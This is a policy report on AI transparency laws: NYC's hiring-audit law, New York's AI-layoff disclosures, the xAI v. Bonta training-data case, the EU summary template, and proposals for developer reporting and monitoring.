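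The main statistic in an audit is the impact ratio, which compares how often a tool selects people from different groups. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the rate for the group the tool selects most often. If a tool sends 40% of male applicants and 30% of female applicants to an interview, the impact ratio for women is 30% divided by 40%, or 0.75. If a tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median.

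Under a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a selection method disadvantages a group. The tool in the example fails this rule with a ratio of 0.75. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so the employer could publish the figure and keep using the tool. Other discrimination laws would still apply, and a rejected applicant's lawyer could cite the figure in court.

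### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for audit reports and notices to candidates as job seekers would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices among 391 employers. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit report. Most of the sampled employers were companies that hire Cornell University graduates, so the sample doesn't represent warehouses or restaurants well.

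It is tempting to conclude that most of these employers were breaking the law, but the study could not show that. The law covers a tool only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human discretion. Under the city's rules, this means that the employer does one of three things:

- relies on the tool's output alone;
- gives the output more weight than any other criterion;
- uses the output to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, including a person's judgement.

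Employers decide for themselves whether they meet this definition. Two companies can buy the same software and get the same score for the same applicant, but only a company that gives the score more weight than any other factor has to publish an audit. Fisher Phillips' *New York lawmakers aim to close loopholes* explains that employers can properly treat themselves as exempt if human managers play the predominant role in the decision.

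An employer might have no audit on its website because it doesn't use automated hiring tools, considers its tool exempt, has never heard of the law, or has decided not to publish its audit. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer is breaking the law. When the team contacted the employers, 26 replied, and 23 said the law did not apply to them. To comply, one company had stopped using automated tools for jobs in New York City.

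Calculating a compliance rate requires knowing how many employers the law covers. Eighteen audits would mean 90% compliance if 20 of the 391 employers used covered tools, but 6% if 300 did.

Employers also have a reason to hide bad results, because a discrimination lawsuit can cost much more than a year of fines at $1,500 a day ($547,500). In a companion study, several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues also know of one employer that removed a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though the employer may have stopped using the tool in the city.

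### What the published audits leave out

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, analysed all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024, contained in 44 reports. Of these audits, 53% included at least one ratio below 0.8. In the earlier study, only nine of 386 ratios were that low. The two results are compatible because the 2025 study counts audits, while the earlier one counts individual ratios, with about 30 in each report.

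Even a good ratio may be unreliable, because 83% of the audits were missing the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose a tool selects 400 of 1,000 men and 340 of 1,000 women, which gives women a ratio of 0.85. Another 200 applicants did not state their sex. If all 200 were women and the tool rejected them all, the women's selection rate would be 340 out of 1,200, or 28%, and their ratio would fall to 0.71.

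When Gerchick and colleagues applied this worst case to the audits that disclosed how many applicants had missing data, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that these applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that these applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the share fell to 28%.

The law also lets an employer post an audit based on pooled data from several companies that use the same tool, and readers often can't tell how much of the data is the employer's own. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington all posted audits of tools from HireVue, which sells hiring software, and the audits seem to include results from the same analyses. Some audits used no data from real applicants. In at least one, the scores came from a random number generator, which treats every group alike, so they contain no information about the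 tool.

### The state's review of enforcement

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement of the law "ineffective". The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had relied mainly on complaints and received very few. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the state auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. Applicants would seldom complain even if the hotline worked, because they rarely know how much weight an employer gave to a score.

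The department had also checked the published material of 32 companies and found one problem. The state's auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) adds that the department did not consistently use the technical help available from another city office.

The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It agreed to conduct interviews and ask for demonstrations of tools where appropriate, which should help it check employers' claims that they are exempt. By November 2026, the department had more money and staff and was enforcing its laws more aggressively in general, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also requires a study of how automated employment tools affect employees.

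### The box on layoff notices

New York State requires businesses with 50 or more employees to give 90 days' notice before closing a site or carrying out a mass layoff. A mass layoff is one that affects at least 250 full-time workers, or at least 25 if they make up a third or more of the site's staff (Gutstein and Uddin, 2025, *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI-Related Layoffs*). In March 2025 the state added a checkbox to the notice form for employers to indicate whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the job losses. Employers that tick it must specify whether the technology was AI or something else, according to TheWrap's *New York Becomes First State to Require Employers Disclose When Layoffs Are Due to AI*.

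National Law Review reports that about a year later, more than 160 companies had filed notices and none had ticked the box. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) reported on 3 December that still no notice had cited AI.

One possible explanation is that automation has contributed to very few large layoffs in the state. If it had contributed to 5% of them and every company had answered accurately, the chance that none of the 160 companies would have ticked the box is less than one in 3,000. At 2%, the chance is about 4%.

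National figures make that hard to believe. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray and Christmas found that employers cited AI for 142,393 US job cuts in the first eleven months of 2026, or 21% of all cuts. But this is a share of jobs, not companies, so a few very large employers could account for most of it. Employers also cited AI much less often in 2025, when many of the 160 companies filed their notices. Some employers may also blame AI in public because it sounds better than weak sales.

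Unclear wording could also explain the empty boxes. Suppose a company moves half of its customer calls to a chatbot, then loses a big contract and closes the call centre. Its managers could honestly disagree about whether automation contributed. Gutstein and Uddin describe the box as mandatory, but the employment lawyer Michael Goldfarb told Giella that employers still need clear guidance on whether it is, and on what counts.

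Companies may also fear for their reputation. Sarah Rodehorst, who runs a company that sells layoff software, told Bloomberg that attributing a layoff to AI carries "real reputational risk", according to Onwards HR's *New York State Updates WARN Notices to Identify Layoffs Tied to AI* (2025). Briefly's *No Company Has Admitted to Replacing Workers With AI in New York* quotes a WIRED article that makes the same point, and adds that economists struggle to trace layoffs to a new technology because companies can take decades to reorganise around it.

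The notices alone can't show which explanation is right. The state could find out more by asking a sample of companies for the internal documents in which managers justified the cuts.

Even an accurate answer would miss jobs that disappear without a layoff. If 200 of a company's 1,000 support workers resign in a year and a chatbot takes over their work, the company files no notice.

### Bills to count the jobs

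Two bills would cover such cases. In June 2026 New York's legislature passed the AI Labor Information Act, which would require annual reports from businesses with more than 50 employees, according to The Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026). Companies would report how they use AI and any layoffs, shorter hours, new hires and unfilled positions that result from it (Lin, 2026, in the Taiwanese news report *紐約州兩項AI法案將生效*). Those that failed to report would have 90 days to correct the problem, after which they could be fined up to $500 a day. Governor Hochul had not signed the bill by early September, when *New York lawmakers push Hochul to act on AI workforce legislation* (2026) appeared.

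The federal proposal is the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat. It would cover major companies and federal agencies, according to Warner's office (*Warner, Hawley to Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Track Number of Jobs Lost to AI*, 2025). Fox News reports that it could also cover some companies that are not publicly traded.

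| | Who reports | What they report | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's layoff notice | Employers planning large layoffs | Whether automation contributed | In force since March 2025 |
| California's SB 951 | Employers planning large layoffs | Whether AI or other automation caused them | Signed in September 2026, applies from 2027 |
| New York's AI Labor Information Act | Businesses with more than 50 employees, and listed companies | Yearly layoffs, hours, hires and unfilled positions linked to AI | Passed in June 2026, unsigned in early September |
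| Federal AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Major companies and federal agencies | Quarterly layoffs, hires and unfilled positions linked to AI | Before Congress |

The Senate's *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) went to committee on 5 November 2025, and three members of the House introduced a version in June 2026. There was no sign by early December that either chamber had passed it, and both versions will lapse unless they become law before this Congress ends in January 2027. The Senate bill was one of six on AI and jobs introduced in the year to mid-March 2026, according to GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts*.

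New York's bill would also make an honest answer less damaging to an employer's reputation, because the state would publish only combined figures. California's labour department will publish a statewide summary every quarter, but Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* notes that SB 951 leaves the existing size thresholds unchanged, so small layoffs will still go unreported.

All four measures leave employers to judge whether AI was the cause. Figures would be easier to check, such as how many people handled customer calls last year, how many do now, and what share of calls a chatbot answers. Developers couldn't supply these figures, because their usage data shows which tasks people give a chatbot but not how many jobs an employer then cuts.

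### What the developer and the employer each know

Suppose 300 employers in New York City use the same developer's tool to score recorded job interviews.

| Question | Developer | Employer |
|---|---|---|
| Which employers use the tool? | Knows from its contracts | Knows only about itself |
| When did an update change the scores? | Knows | Knows only if the developer tells it |
| Does the same person score badly everywhere? | Could find out by matching records | Cannot tell |
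| How much does the score count in the final decision? | Seldom knows | Knows |
| Whom did the employer hire, and how did they perform? | Seldom knows | Knows |
| Did the employer cut recruiting staff? | Seldom knows | Knows |

An employer's choice of cut-off can make a tool that looks fair on average much less fair. Suppose equal numbers of men and women apply, and 54% of the men and 46% of the women score above the median. The audit would give women a ratio of 0.85. But if one employer interviews only the top tenth of applicants, which includes 12% of the men and 8% of the women, the ratio there is 0.67. A pooled audit would not reveal this, and the developer might not know the employer's cut-off.

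The developer can see patterns that no employer can. If the tool misinterprets an applicant's accent, she may get a low score from ten employers in a row. Each employer sees only its own score, but the developer has all ten. Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, warn that when many organisations reuse one model, its biases can affect the same people in one decision after another.

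Raman and colleagues want companies that supply general-purpose models to disclose who uses them, and deployers to disclose what they use the models for and which social groups their users belong to. They do not think all of this needs to be public. For example, deployers could give demographic data only to auditors and government agencies.

Local Law 144 places duties only on employers and employment agencies, partly because the city has no authority over developers based elsewhere. As a result, an auditor working for an employer often has no direct access to the tool's training data or inner workings. The law leaves the form of access and the choice of evidence largely to the auditor (Cen and Alur, 2024, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*). Some state legislators have proposed letting applicants sue developers and vendors as well as employers. Cunningham and Witt report that,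 from October 2027, Connecticut will require deployers to tell applicants a tool's trade name. This would at least help researchers connect complaints about the same product at different companies.

A developer's customer list would help the city more than another search of employers' websites. If the developer in the example filed its list in confidence and only 18 of its 300 customers had published audits, the department could ask the other 282 for an audit or a written reason why they were exempt. It could then count how many of the tool's users the law covers and calculate what share of them comply.

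Wright and colleagues would go further and apply the law to any tool that scores or ranks applicants, however much weight the employer gives the result. That would burden some employers that barely look at the scores and remove an incentive to rely less on them. But a company on the developer's list that had no audit would then be violating the law, and the department could act.

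## xAI v. Bonta on trade secrets, free speech and compelled disclosure

In December 2025, xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, in federal court to block AB 2013, a state law that makes developers publish a summary of the data they used to train their AI systems. The case, *xAI v. Bonta*, has reached the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, whose reasoning could limit what those states can make AI companies disclose on any subject. At least one developer would probably also sue over a stricter law, such as one that made developers hand over their customer lists or publish how often their chatbots harm people.

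### What AB 2013 requires

AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to anyone who builds or substantially modifies a generative AI system that Californians can use, and it covers systems released since January 2022. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the law has no threshold for company size, so a start-up has the same duty as OpenAI. The only exemptions are for systems used solely for security, operating aircraft or national defence.

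The developer must post on its website a "high-level summary" of its datasets that covers at least twelve topics. In its *Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), xAI objected to some of these topics much more than others.

| Topic | Did xAI claim the answer as a trade secret? |
|---|---|
| Sources or owners of the datasets | Yes |
| How the datasets serve the system's purpose | Yes |
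| Number of data points, in general ranges | Yes |
| Types of data points | Yes |
| Whether the developer bought or licensed the data | Yes |
| Whether copyright, trademarks or patents protect any of it | Only if "yes" or "no" isn't enough |
| Whether it includes personal information | Only if "yes" or "no" isn't enough |
| Whether it includes aggregate consumer information | Only if "yes" or "no" isn't enough |
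| Whether the developer cleaned or processed it, and why | Only if "yes" or "no" isn't enough |
| Whether the developer used synthetic data | Only if "yes" or "no" isn't enough |
| When the developer collected the data | No specific claim |
| When the developer first used the data | No specific claim |

According to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), xAI's complaint called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". Yet on seven of the twelve topics the law requires developers to disclose, xAI either made no specific claim or objected only to answers longer than one word. One of those seven needs a longer answer, because developers must explain why they cleaned their data.

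AB 2013 sets no penalties of its own. California would probably enforce it through its unfair competition law, and the state's Justice Department has requested money to do so.

### What the first summaries reveal

OpenAI's summary covers all its systems together and lists broad sources: public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. Popular AI reports that xAI's summary also lists only broad groups, such as public internet data and third-party material. *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) describes Anthropic's and OpenAI's summaries as "high-level and general", especially OpenAI's.

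An illustrator who wants to know whether Grok trained on her drawings might learn where to look and when xAI collected its data, but not whether any particular drawing was included, because the law does not expressly require a list of works. A hospital choosing between two models would learn even less, since almost any large developer could truthfully name the same few groups of sources.

These thin summaries also weaken xAI's case. As Sokhansanj explains, a developer can comply without revealing anything valuable if the attorney general accepts them as sufficient. Demanding more detail would inform the public better but strengthen xAI's trade secret claim, so California can defend the law most easily when it requires the least disclosure.

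### xAI's three claims

xAI argues first that the law takes its property. The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use without paying for it, and the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that this protection extends to trade secrets. Monsanto had given federal regulators test data on its pesticides. The court decided that disclosing the data would be a taking if the law had promised confidentiality when Monsanto submitted it, but not if Monsanto had submitted it knowing that the government might release it.

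Much therefore depends on what xAI could have expected. It began developing models in spring 2023 and first released Grok-1 that November, before legislators introduced AB 2013 in January 2024, so it has a fair argument about that model. The argument is weaker for Grok-3 and Grok-4, which came out in 2025, after the governor signed the law, although xAI may have collected some of their data earlier. A law that covered only future models or future periods would largely avoid this problem.

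xAI says the loss would be severe because rivals would copy its choice of data. It gives the example of a developer that trains a legal AI on a less obvious source of court documents and loses its advantage as soon as competitors learn the source's name. It also relies on *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), in which another federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that could have made cigarette ingredient lists public. xAI argues that consumers would gain little in return because they care how well a model works and lack the expertise to judge its datasets.

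xAI's second claim rests on the First Amendment, which protects people and companies from compelled speech as well as censorship. That protection can cover plain facts a speaker would rather not disclose. xAI also argues that AB 2013 favours some viewpoints, because it exempts security and defence systems and, in xAI's reading, aims to expose data that California considers biased. Sokhansanj finds the exemptions argument weak.

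Finally, xAI calls the law too vague to follow. The law does not define "dataset" or "data point", and xAI says it cannot tell whether a summary should be "100 words or 100 pages". This is a reasonable complaint about the drafting, even if it doesn't make the law unconstitutional.

### Why the district court refused an injunction

On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) describes his order in detail. He agreed that xAI had the right to sue, because it had posted only a limited summary, the day after it filed the case, and California would not rule out taking action against it. But xAI also had to show that it was likely to win, and he found that it had not done so on any of its claims.

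Bernal accepted that a dataset could in principle be a trade secret. But a company has to identify its secret precisely enough to separate it from what everyone in the field knows, and xAI had written mostly about AI companies in general. It did not allege that its own datasets were unique, that they differed greatly in size from its competitors', or that its cleaning methods were distinctive. Courts often let companies file such details under seal, so xAI may be able to fix this part of its case.

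The free speech claim depends mainly on how strictly a court examines the law. Judges have three tests to choose from.

| Test | What California would have to show | Who favours it |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | The law serves a compelling interest and is tightly fitted to it | xAI |
| Intermediate scrutiny | The law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary | The district court |
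| The *Zauderer* test | The law is reasonably related to a substantial interest and is not unduly burdensome | California and its supporters |

The *Zauderer* test, named after a 1985 case about a lawyer's advertisements, is the most lenient of the three, although PPC Land describes it as stricter than the test Bernal used. It applies only to commercial speech that is "purely factual and uncontroversial".

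Bernal chose intermediate scrutiny because he thought the summaries were probably commercial speech. He relied on *Stolfi*, a 2025 decision in which the Ninth Circuit upheld an Oregon law that makes drug companies report pricing information. He reasoned that AB 2013 similarly gives people information that helps them choose between products. He dismissed the argument about bias because the wording xAI objected to came from a labour federation's advocacy documents, not from the law or any legislator.

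The ruling was closer than the result suggests. Bernal saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win on free speech. He did not believe that training data summaries would be useless to every consumer, but he had too little evidence to decide whether the law went further than necessary. On vagueness, he noted that xAI had used the word "dataset" throughout its complaint without apparent difficulty.

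### The appeal

xAI's opening brief to the Ninth Circuit, in May, called the ruling "flawed from top to bottom", according to Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. The company argues that commercial speech means speech that proposes a sale, which a list of data sources does not do. It also says that *Stolfi* concerned reports to a government agency, while AB 2013 makes companies address the public directly. In its reply in September, xAI argued that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what to collect.

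California responds that facts which help people choose an AI system are "classic commercial speech" (quoted in MLex, *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court*, 2026). Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a non-profit that filed a brief with a coalition of 28 scholars and civil society groups, points out that xAI's definition omits the word "usually" from the Supreme Court's statement that commercial speech is "usually" defined as speech that proposes a transaction. The group adds that companies seldom want to publish the facts that disclosure laws require. No drug manufacturer profits from listing dangerous interactions, but courts still treat such warnings as commercial speech.

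The group compares AB 2013 to an ingredient label, and says xAI's lawyer made the same comparison at the February hearing while arguing about trade secrets. The comparison helps California because AB 2013 does not ask for algorithms or source code, just as a label lists flour without giving the recipe. It also helps xAI, because the law asks for the "sources or owners" of datasets, while a label doesn't usually name the mill that made the flour.

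Even the Knight First Amendment Institute, a leading free speech organisation, supported California, though its brief addresses only the First Amendment and not the property claim. The institute's case page, *xAI v. Bonta*, summarises its argument that courts should apply a relaxed test to laws that help spread accurate information about commercial products, and that under this test the law does not unduly burden xAI. In the institute's *Public needs greater transparency into how generative AI systems are built*, Stephany Kim, one of its lawyers, said AI companies "shouldn't also be the ones deciding what the public gets to know".

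The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on 18 November 2026. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end, according to Popular AI. The question is fair because the twelve topics are a minimum and the law does not specify how detailed a summary must be. The court had not published a decision by 28 November. Its ruling will decide only whether xAI gets temporary relief, and Bernal has paused the rest of the case until the court rules. Developers must keep publishing summaries in the meantime.

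### Why the case reaches beyond training data

A ruling for xAI on property or vagueness would probably do limited damage to other laws, because legislators could add protection for trade secrets or define their terms. A broad ruling on free speech would be much harder to address by redrafting. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois act among the laws at risk. Even intermediate scrutiny would give companies a firmer basis for lawsuits that could delay new rules. Opponents of the suit whom Transformer interviewed thought xAI would probably lose, but they intervened because a loss for California would have serious consequences.

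The Supreme Court may change the rules first. Drug companies have asked it to overturn *Stolfi*, and on 22 June 2026 it invited the federal government to comment. *Justices’ “CVSG” Signals Interest in Drug Companies’ Challenge to Oregon Compelled Speech* (Morgan, 2026) reports that the court does this for only about a dozen of the thousands of petitions it receives each term, so the request suggests interest in the case. The drug companies' trade association, PhRMA (2026), argues that *Stolfi* lets a government get a lenient test just by calling a requirement necessary for "transparency". If the Supreme Court agreed, Bernal's ruling would lose its main support. But Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology says two Ninth Circuit decisions from 2019 would still lead to the same result.

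### What the Ninth Circuit rejected in X Corp. v. Bonta

X Corp., another of Musk's companies, has already won a similar dispute with California. AB 587 required social media companies to report to the state on how their terms of service dealt with hate speech or racism, extremism, disinformation, harassment and foreign political interference, and to give statistics on posts they had flagged in those categories. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit held that this requirement probably violated the First Amendment, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *California Social Media Platform Reporting Mandate Likely Violates the First Amendment* reported.

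The court objected because the categories were politically contested. To say whether it had a policy on "extremism", a company had to adopt the state's vocabulary and reveal its opinion on what counts as extreme. The court accepted that a company's existing terms of service might be commercial speech. So a state can probably require a platform to publish its existing rules, but not to explain its position on topics the state has picked.

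xAI says AB 2013 has the same fault. The resemblance is weak, because the date on which a company collected its data expresses no opinion. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology also notes that xAI has dropped its argument that the summaries are controversial or not factual.

A second distinction appears in litigation over California's climate laws. In November 2025 the Ninth Circuit temporarily blocked SB 261, which requires companies to report their climate-related financial risks, but let SB 253, which requires emissions figures, go ahead during the appeal, according to King & Spalding's *Ninth Circuit Hears Oral Argument on California’s SB 253 and SB 261*. FBT Gibbons' *After Ninth Circuit’s SB 261 Oral Argument* describes the judges at the January 2026 hearing as concerned with the boundary between standardised facts and narrative that depends on a company's judgement. The orders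 were provisional, but they suggest how the court might treat reports on AI in everyday use.

| Possible report | Would it count as factual and uncontroversial? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Number of users in the state | Very probably | It is a simple count |
| Electricity used for a standard set of tasks | Very probably | The company reads a meter and follows a set method |
| Crisis referrals, as under SB 243 | Probably | The company counts its own actions |
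| Share of set test conversations in which the chatbot failed to offer a crisis line | Probably | Anyone can check the answer against the test |
| Share of real conversations with a harmful answer | Uncertain | Experts disagree about what is harmful |
| Share of answers that contain political misinformation | Doubtful | The category is as contested as those in AB 587 |
| Essay on the dangers the company's products pose to society | Doubtful | It consists mostly of the company's opinions |

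A reporting requirement can face a free speech challenge even if it asks only for numbers. AB 587 required statistics that a company could produce only by deciding which posts were racist or extremist. The clinicians who rated ChatGPT's answers for OpenAI often disagreed, so a developer could plausibly object to publishing a rate of "bad" answers as though it were a fact. A state could reduce the problem by naming the test in the report, as in "The chatbot gave no crisis line in 9% of the state's test conversations," because that statement is true even if people dispute the test.

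The lenient test also applies to a report only if it is commercial speech. A failure rate clearly helps a parent choose a chatbot. A user count is less obviously useful to a buyer, though the state could argue that nobody can interpret the number of failures without it. Figures on jobs would be harder to defend, because they concern a product's effect on the economy more than its quality.

This reasoning could also make the laws on catastrophic risk easier to challenge. The safety frameworks that SB 53 requires are long accounts of how a company judges and manages danger. That makes them more like the climate-risk reports that the Ninth Circuit blocked than the emissions figures it allowed. If courts adopt that distinction, a plain table of usage and failures could be safer from challenge than the documents developers already have to publish.

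### The EU's template for training data

The EU also requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. The European Commission issued a standard template in July 2025, and developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models released before August 2025.

| | California's AB 2013 | EU template |
|---|---|---|
| Format | The developer's choice | A set form |
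| Amount of data | General ranges | Wide bands, such as 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens of text |
| Scraped websites | "Sources or owners", with no set level of detail | The top 10% of domains by amount of content, with a shorter list for smaller companies |
| Licensed data | Whether the developer bought or licensed any | Whether the developer licensed any, and of what type, but not from whom |
| List of individual works | Not required | Not required |

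The template addresses xAI's complaint about vagueness by showing developers how much they have to write. It also gives the illustrator more information. She can check whether a large art site where she posts her drawings is among the listed domains, but if she posts them only on her own small website, it probably won't be listed, even if the developer copied every page.

The EU protects trade secrets mainly by asking for less detail about the data that rivals would find hardest to obtain. A competitor can guess that a developer scraped the largest websites, but may not know which publishers sold it their archives. The size bands are so wide that they reveal almost nothing, since a model trained on two billion tokens shares a band with one trained on nine trillion.

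European summaries could also affect the California case over AB 2013, because xAI could not claim a source as a trade secret if it had already named that source in Europe.

### Ways to disclose without giving away secrets

The law has options between making developers publish everything and letting them publish nothing. Suppose a developer trains a medical chatbot on 12 trillion tokens of text, including a licensed archive of doctors' letters that no rival has. In the developer's own tests, the chatbot gives dangerous advice about drug doses in 0.4% of conversations. A law could protect the developer's secrets in six ways.

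| Method | What the public would see | What it protects | What the public loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregation | "Licensed medical text", and one error rate for all users | The name of the archive and the privacy of users | Differences between groups |
| Ranges | "More than 10 trillion tokens" and "under 1% of conversations" | Exact quantities | Changes within a range |
| Delay | The archive's name after two years | The developer's head start | Information while it is still useful |
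| Redaction | The full report with some passages blacked out | Whatever the developer can justify removing | The removed facts, and any easy way to tell whether the removal was fair |
| Confidential filing | Little or nothing, while a regulator sees everything | Secrets and security details | The chance to check the regulator's work |
| Outside audit | An auditor's conclusion | The records behind it | The evidence for the conclusion |

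Aggregation is well suited to usage data but can hide harm to the people most at risk. If children account for a tenth of the conversations, an overall error rate of 0.4% could mean 0.1% for adults and 3.1% for children. Ranges can also conceal a trend. If a rate quadrupled from 0.2% to 0.8%, the developer would report "under 1%" both times.

It makes sense to delay naming the archive, because the name loses commercial value as rivals find other data. But the error rate should not be delayed, because patients need to know about dangerous doses while they are using the chatbot, and after two years the developer will probably have replaced the model.

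AB 2013 gives developers no way to mark information as confidential, and xAI made this part of its case. SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets, which Sokhansanj calls a "safety valve" that lowers the risk of a successful property claim. But the developer decides what to remove, so redaction works better where a regulator also receives the full text, as under the EU's Digital Services Act.

Under Oregon's drug-price law, companies report to the state, which may put the information online but can release trade secrets only if it decides that doing so is in the public interest, according to PYMNTS. This system has two legal advantages. An official weighs each secret separately, and xAI complains that AB 2013 lacks this step. Bernal's order also suggests that courts may examine reports to a government less strictly than statements to the public. The Oregon law's future depends on the drug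 companies' petition to the Supreme Court. Scherer (2026), in *Drug-pricing dispute at US Supreme Court raises trade secret disclosure questions*, reports that legal experts expect a ruling on confidential business information to matter well beyond medicines.

An audit is the only one of the six methods that tests whether a disclosure is true. In a copyright lawsuit, Meta listed nine magazine issues, spread over 17 years, as material it had used to train its AI. The judge said the idea that there were only nine "seems rather fanciful to me", according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*. The copyright owners could challenge the list in court, but nobody has that role when a company posts a summary on its website. An auditor with access to the data could check the summary, but the public would still have to trust the auditor, especially under a law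 like California's SB 1119, which keeps full audit reports confidential.

All six methods address trade secret concerns better than free speech concerns. If a state made developers report "political misinformation", a company would have to apply that contested label whether it published an exact figure, gave a range or waited two years. A neutral definition would remedy that problem.

Some of what the medical chatbot's developer knows needs less protection than the rest. The developer could publish the error rate promptly, with separate figures for adults and children, because this would not help a rival much. It could give the amount of training data as a range and name the archive only to the regulator. An auditor could check the error rate against the test results, and that check matters more to patients than the archive's name.

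## Proposals for wider reporting, and the case for keeping it narrow

Even if the courts uphold laws like AB 2013, legislators still have to decide how much developers should report. Three groups of researchers have designed reports that would cover much more than catastrophic risk, and others want to build on the rules that protect investors. Supporters of narrow laws, including some developers, reply that wider duties would burden small companies and make the most important warnings harder to notice.

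### A regular report, as in social media

Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024), in *Foundation Model Transparency Reports*, proposed that AI developers publish transparency reports like those Google began issuing in 2010, which counted government requests for user data or the removal of content. Six companies issued such reports in 2012 and more than 60 did in 2015, after Edward Snowden, a former US intelligence contractor, exposed mass surveillance. In 2015 the online marketplace Etsy was the first to include figures on how it enforced its own rules. Those figures are closer to what a regulator needs from a chatbot developer than counts of government requests are.

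Bommasani and colleagues drew six principles from the strengths and failings of these reports. Social media companies have generally followed the first three in the table and neglected the others. The last column compares the principles with AI reporting in late 2026.

| Principle | What it means | How far AI reporting follows it |
|---|---|---|
| Centralisation | Readers find everything in one predictable place | Partly; developers spread information over system cards, blog posts and data pages |
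| Structure | The report has fixed headings | In the EU's templates, but not under California's AB 2013 |
| Context | The company explains what readers need to interpret a figure | Sometimes, as in Google's account of its energy figure |
| Independent specification | Someone other than the company decides what goes in | For catastrophic risk, training data and crisis referrals, but not for usage or rates of harm |
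| Standardisation | Every company reports the same things in the same form | Mostly in the EU; Anthropic and OpenAI still define work differently |
| Methodology | The company explains how it calculated each figure | For usage studies, but not for the accuracy of OpenAI's distress detector |

The voluntary reports that some developers file for Stanford's transparency index, for which outside researchers choose the questions, come closest to the full design.

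Two design details would solve problems that existing laws have run into. A developer that withholds an answer should leave the field visibly blank and, where possible, explain why. Under New York City's audit law, readers can't tell why a report is missing. Developers should also estimate misuse from random samples, as some social media companies do for hate speech, instead of counting only the violations they catch.

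### Linking usage, incidents and safeguards

Even if every developer published a report, the evidence would still be scattered. The company that runs a model can see how heavily each customer uses it. The company that built an app on the model knows what the app is for and how it protects users. The harm may come to light in a court or a hospital. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, want governments to combine this evidence and use it to choose remedies.

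Suppose three legal advice apps run on the same model, and tenants complain that the apps gave them the wrong deadline for answering an eviction notice.

| App | Eviction questions a month | Confirmed complaints | Complaints per 100,000 questions | Checks deadlines against court rules? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400,000 | 40 | 10 | Yes |
| B | 20,000 | 12 | 60 | No |
| C | 100,000 | 11 | 11 | Yes |

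A regulator with only the complaints would start with app A, which accounts for 40 of the 63. The usage figures show that B's complaint rate is about six times that of the other two. The last column suggests that the cause is B's missing check. If so, adding the check would cut B's complaints from 12 a month to about two.

Twelve complaints is a small number, but chance alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large. B's users might have harder cases, though, or a local charity might be helping them complain. The regulator could test whether the missing check explains the gap by asking B to switch it on for a random half of its users. The regulator needed all three kinds of data to think of this test, and no company in the example holds all three.

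Usage data could also give an early warning. Stein and colleagues note that the data could show when many employers rely on the same few systems to screen CVs, before anyone has proved discrimination.

The evidence from other industries is encouraging but mixed. Hospitals get the most from incident reports when each report leads to a standard corrective step. Accident investigators have sharply reduced transport deaths, but only in high-income countries. Requiring some of the data could also create problems. Figures on use by industry might show competitors where to sell, and a company would look better on counts of closed accounts if it detected less misuse. California's count of crisis referrals has the same fault.

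Stein and colleagues therefore suggest that governments begin with a few figures, see whether they are useful and then ask better questions. Britain's statistics office already works this way with other businesses. It receives aggregated data from payment companies and can legally require businesses to answer its surveys.

### Starting from the reader

Partnership on AI's *AI Disclosure Recommendations* (2026), a draft published for testing in July, starts with who will read a report and what decision it might help them make. Under reporting standards, information is "material" if leaving it out or misstating it could reasonably be expected to influence the reader's decisions. Financial materiality concerns investors and lenders, while impact materiality concerns readers such as governments, academics and civil society groups, who want to know about effects on people and the environment.

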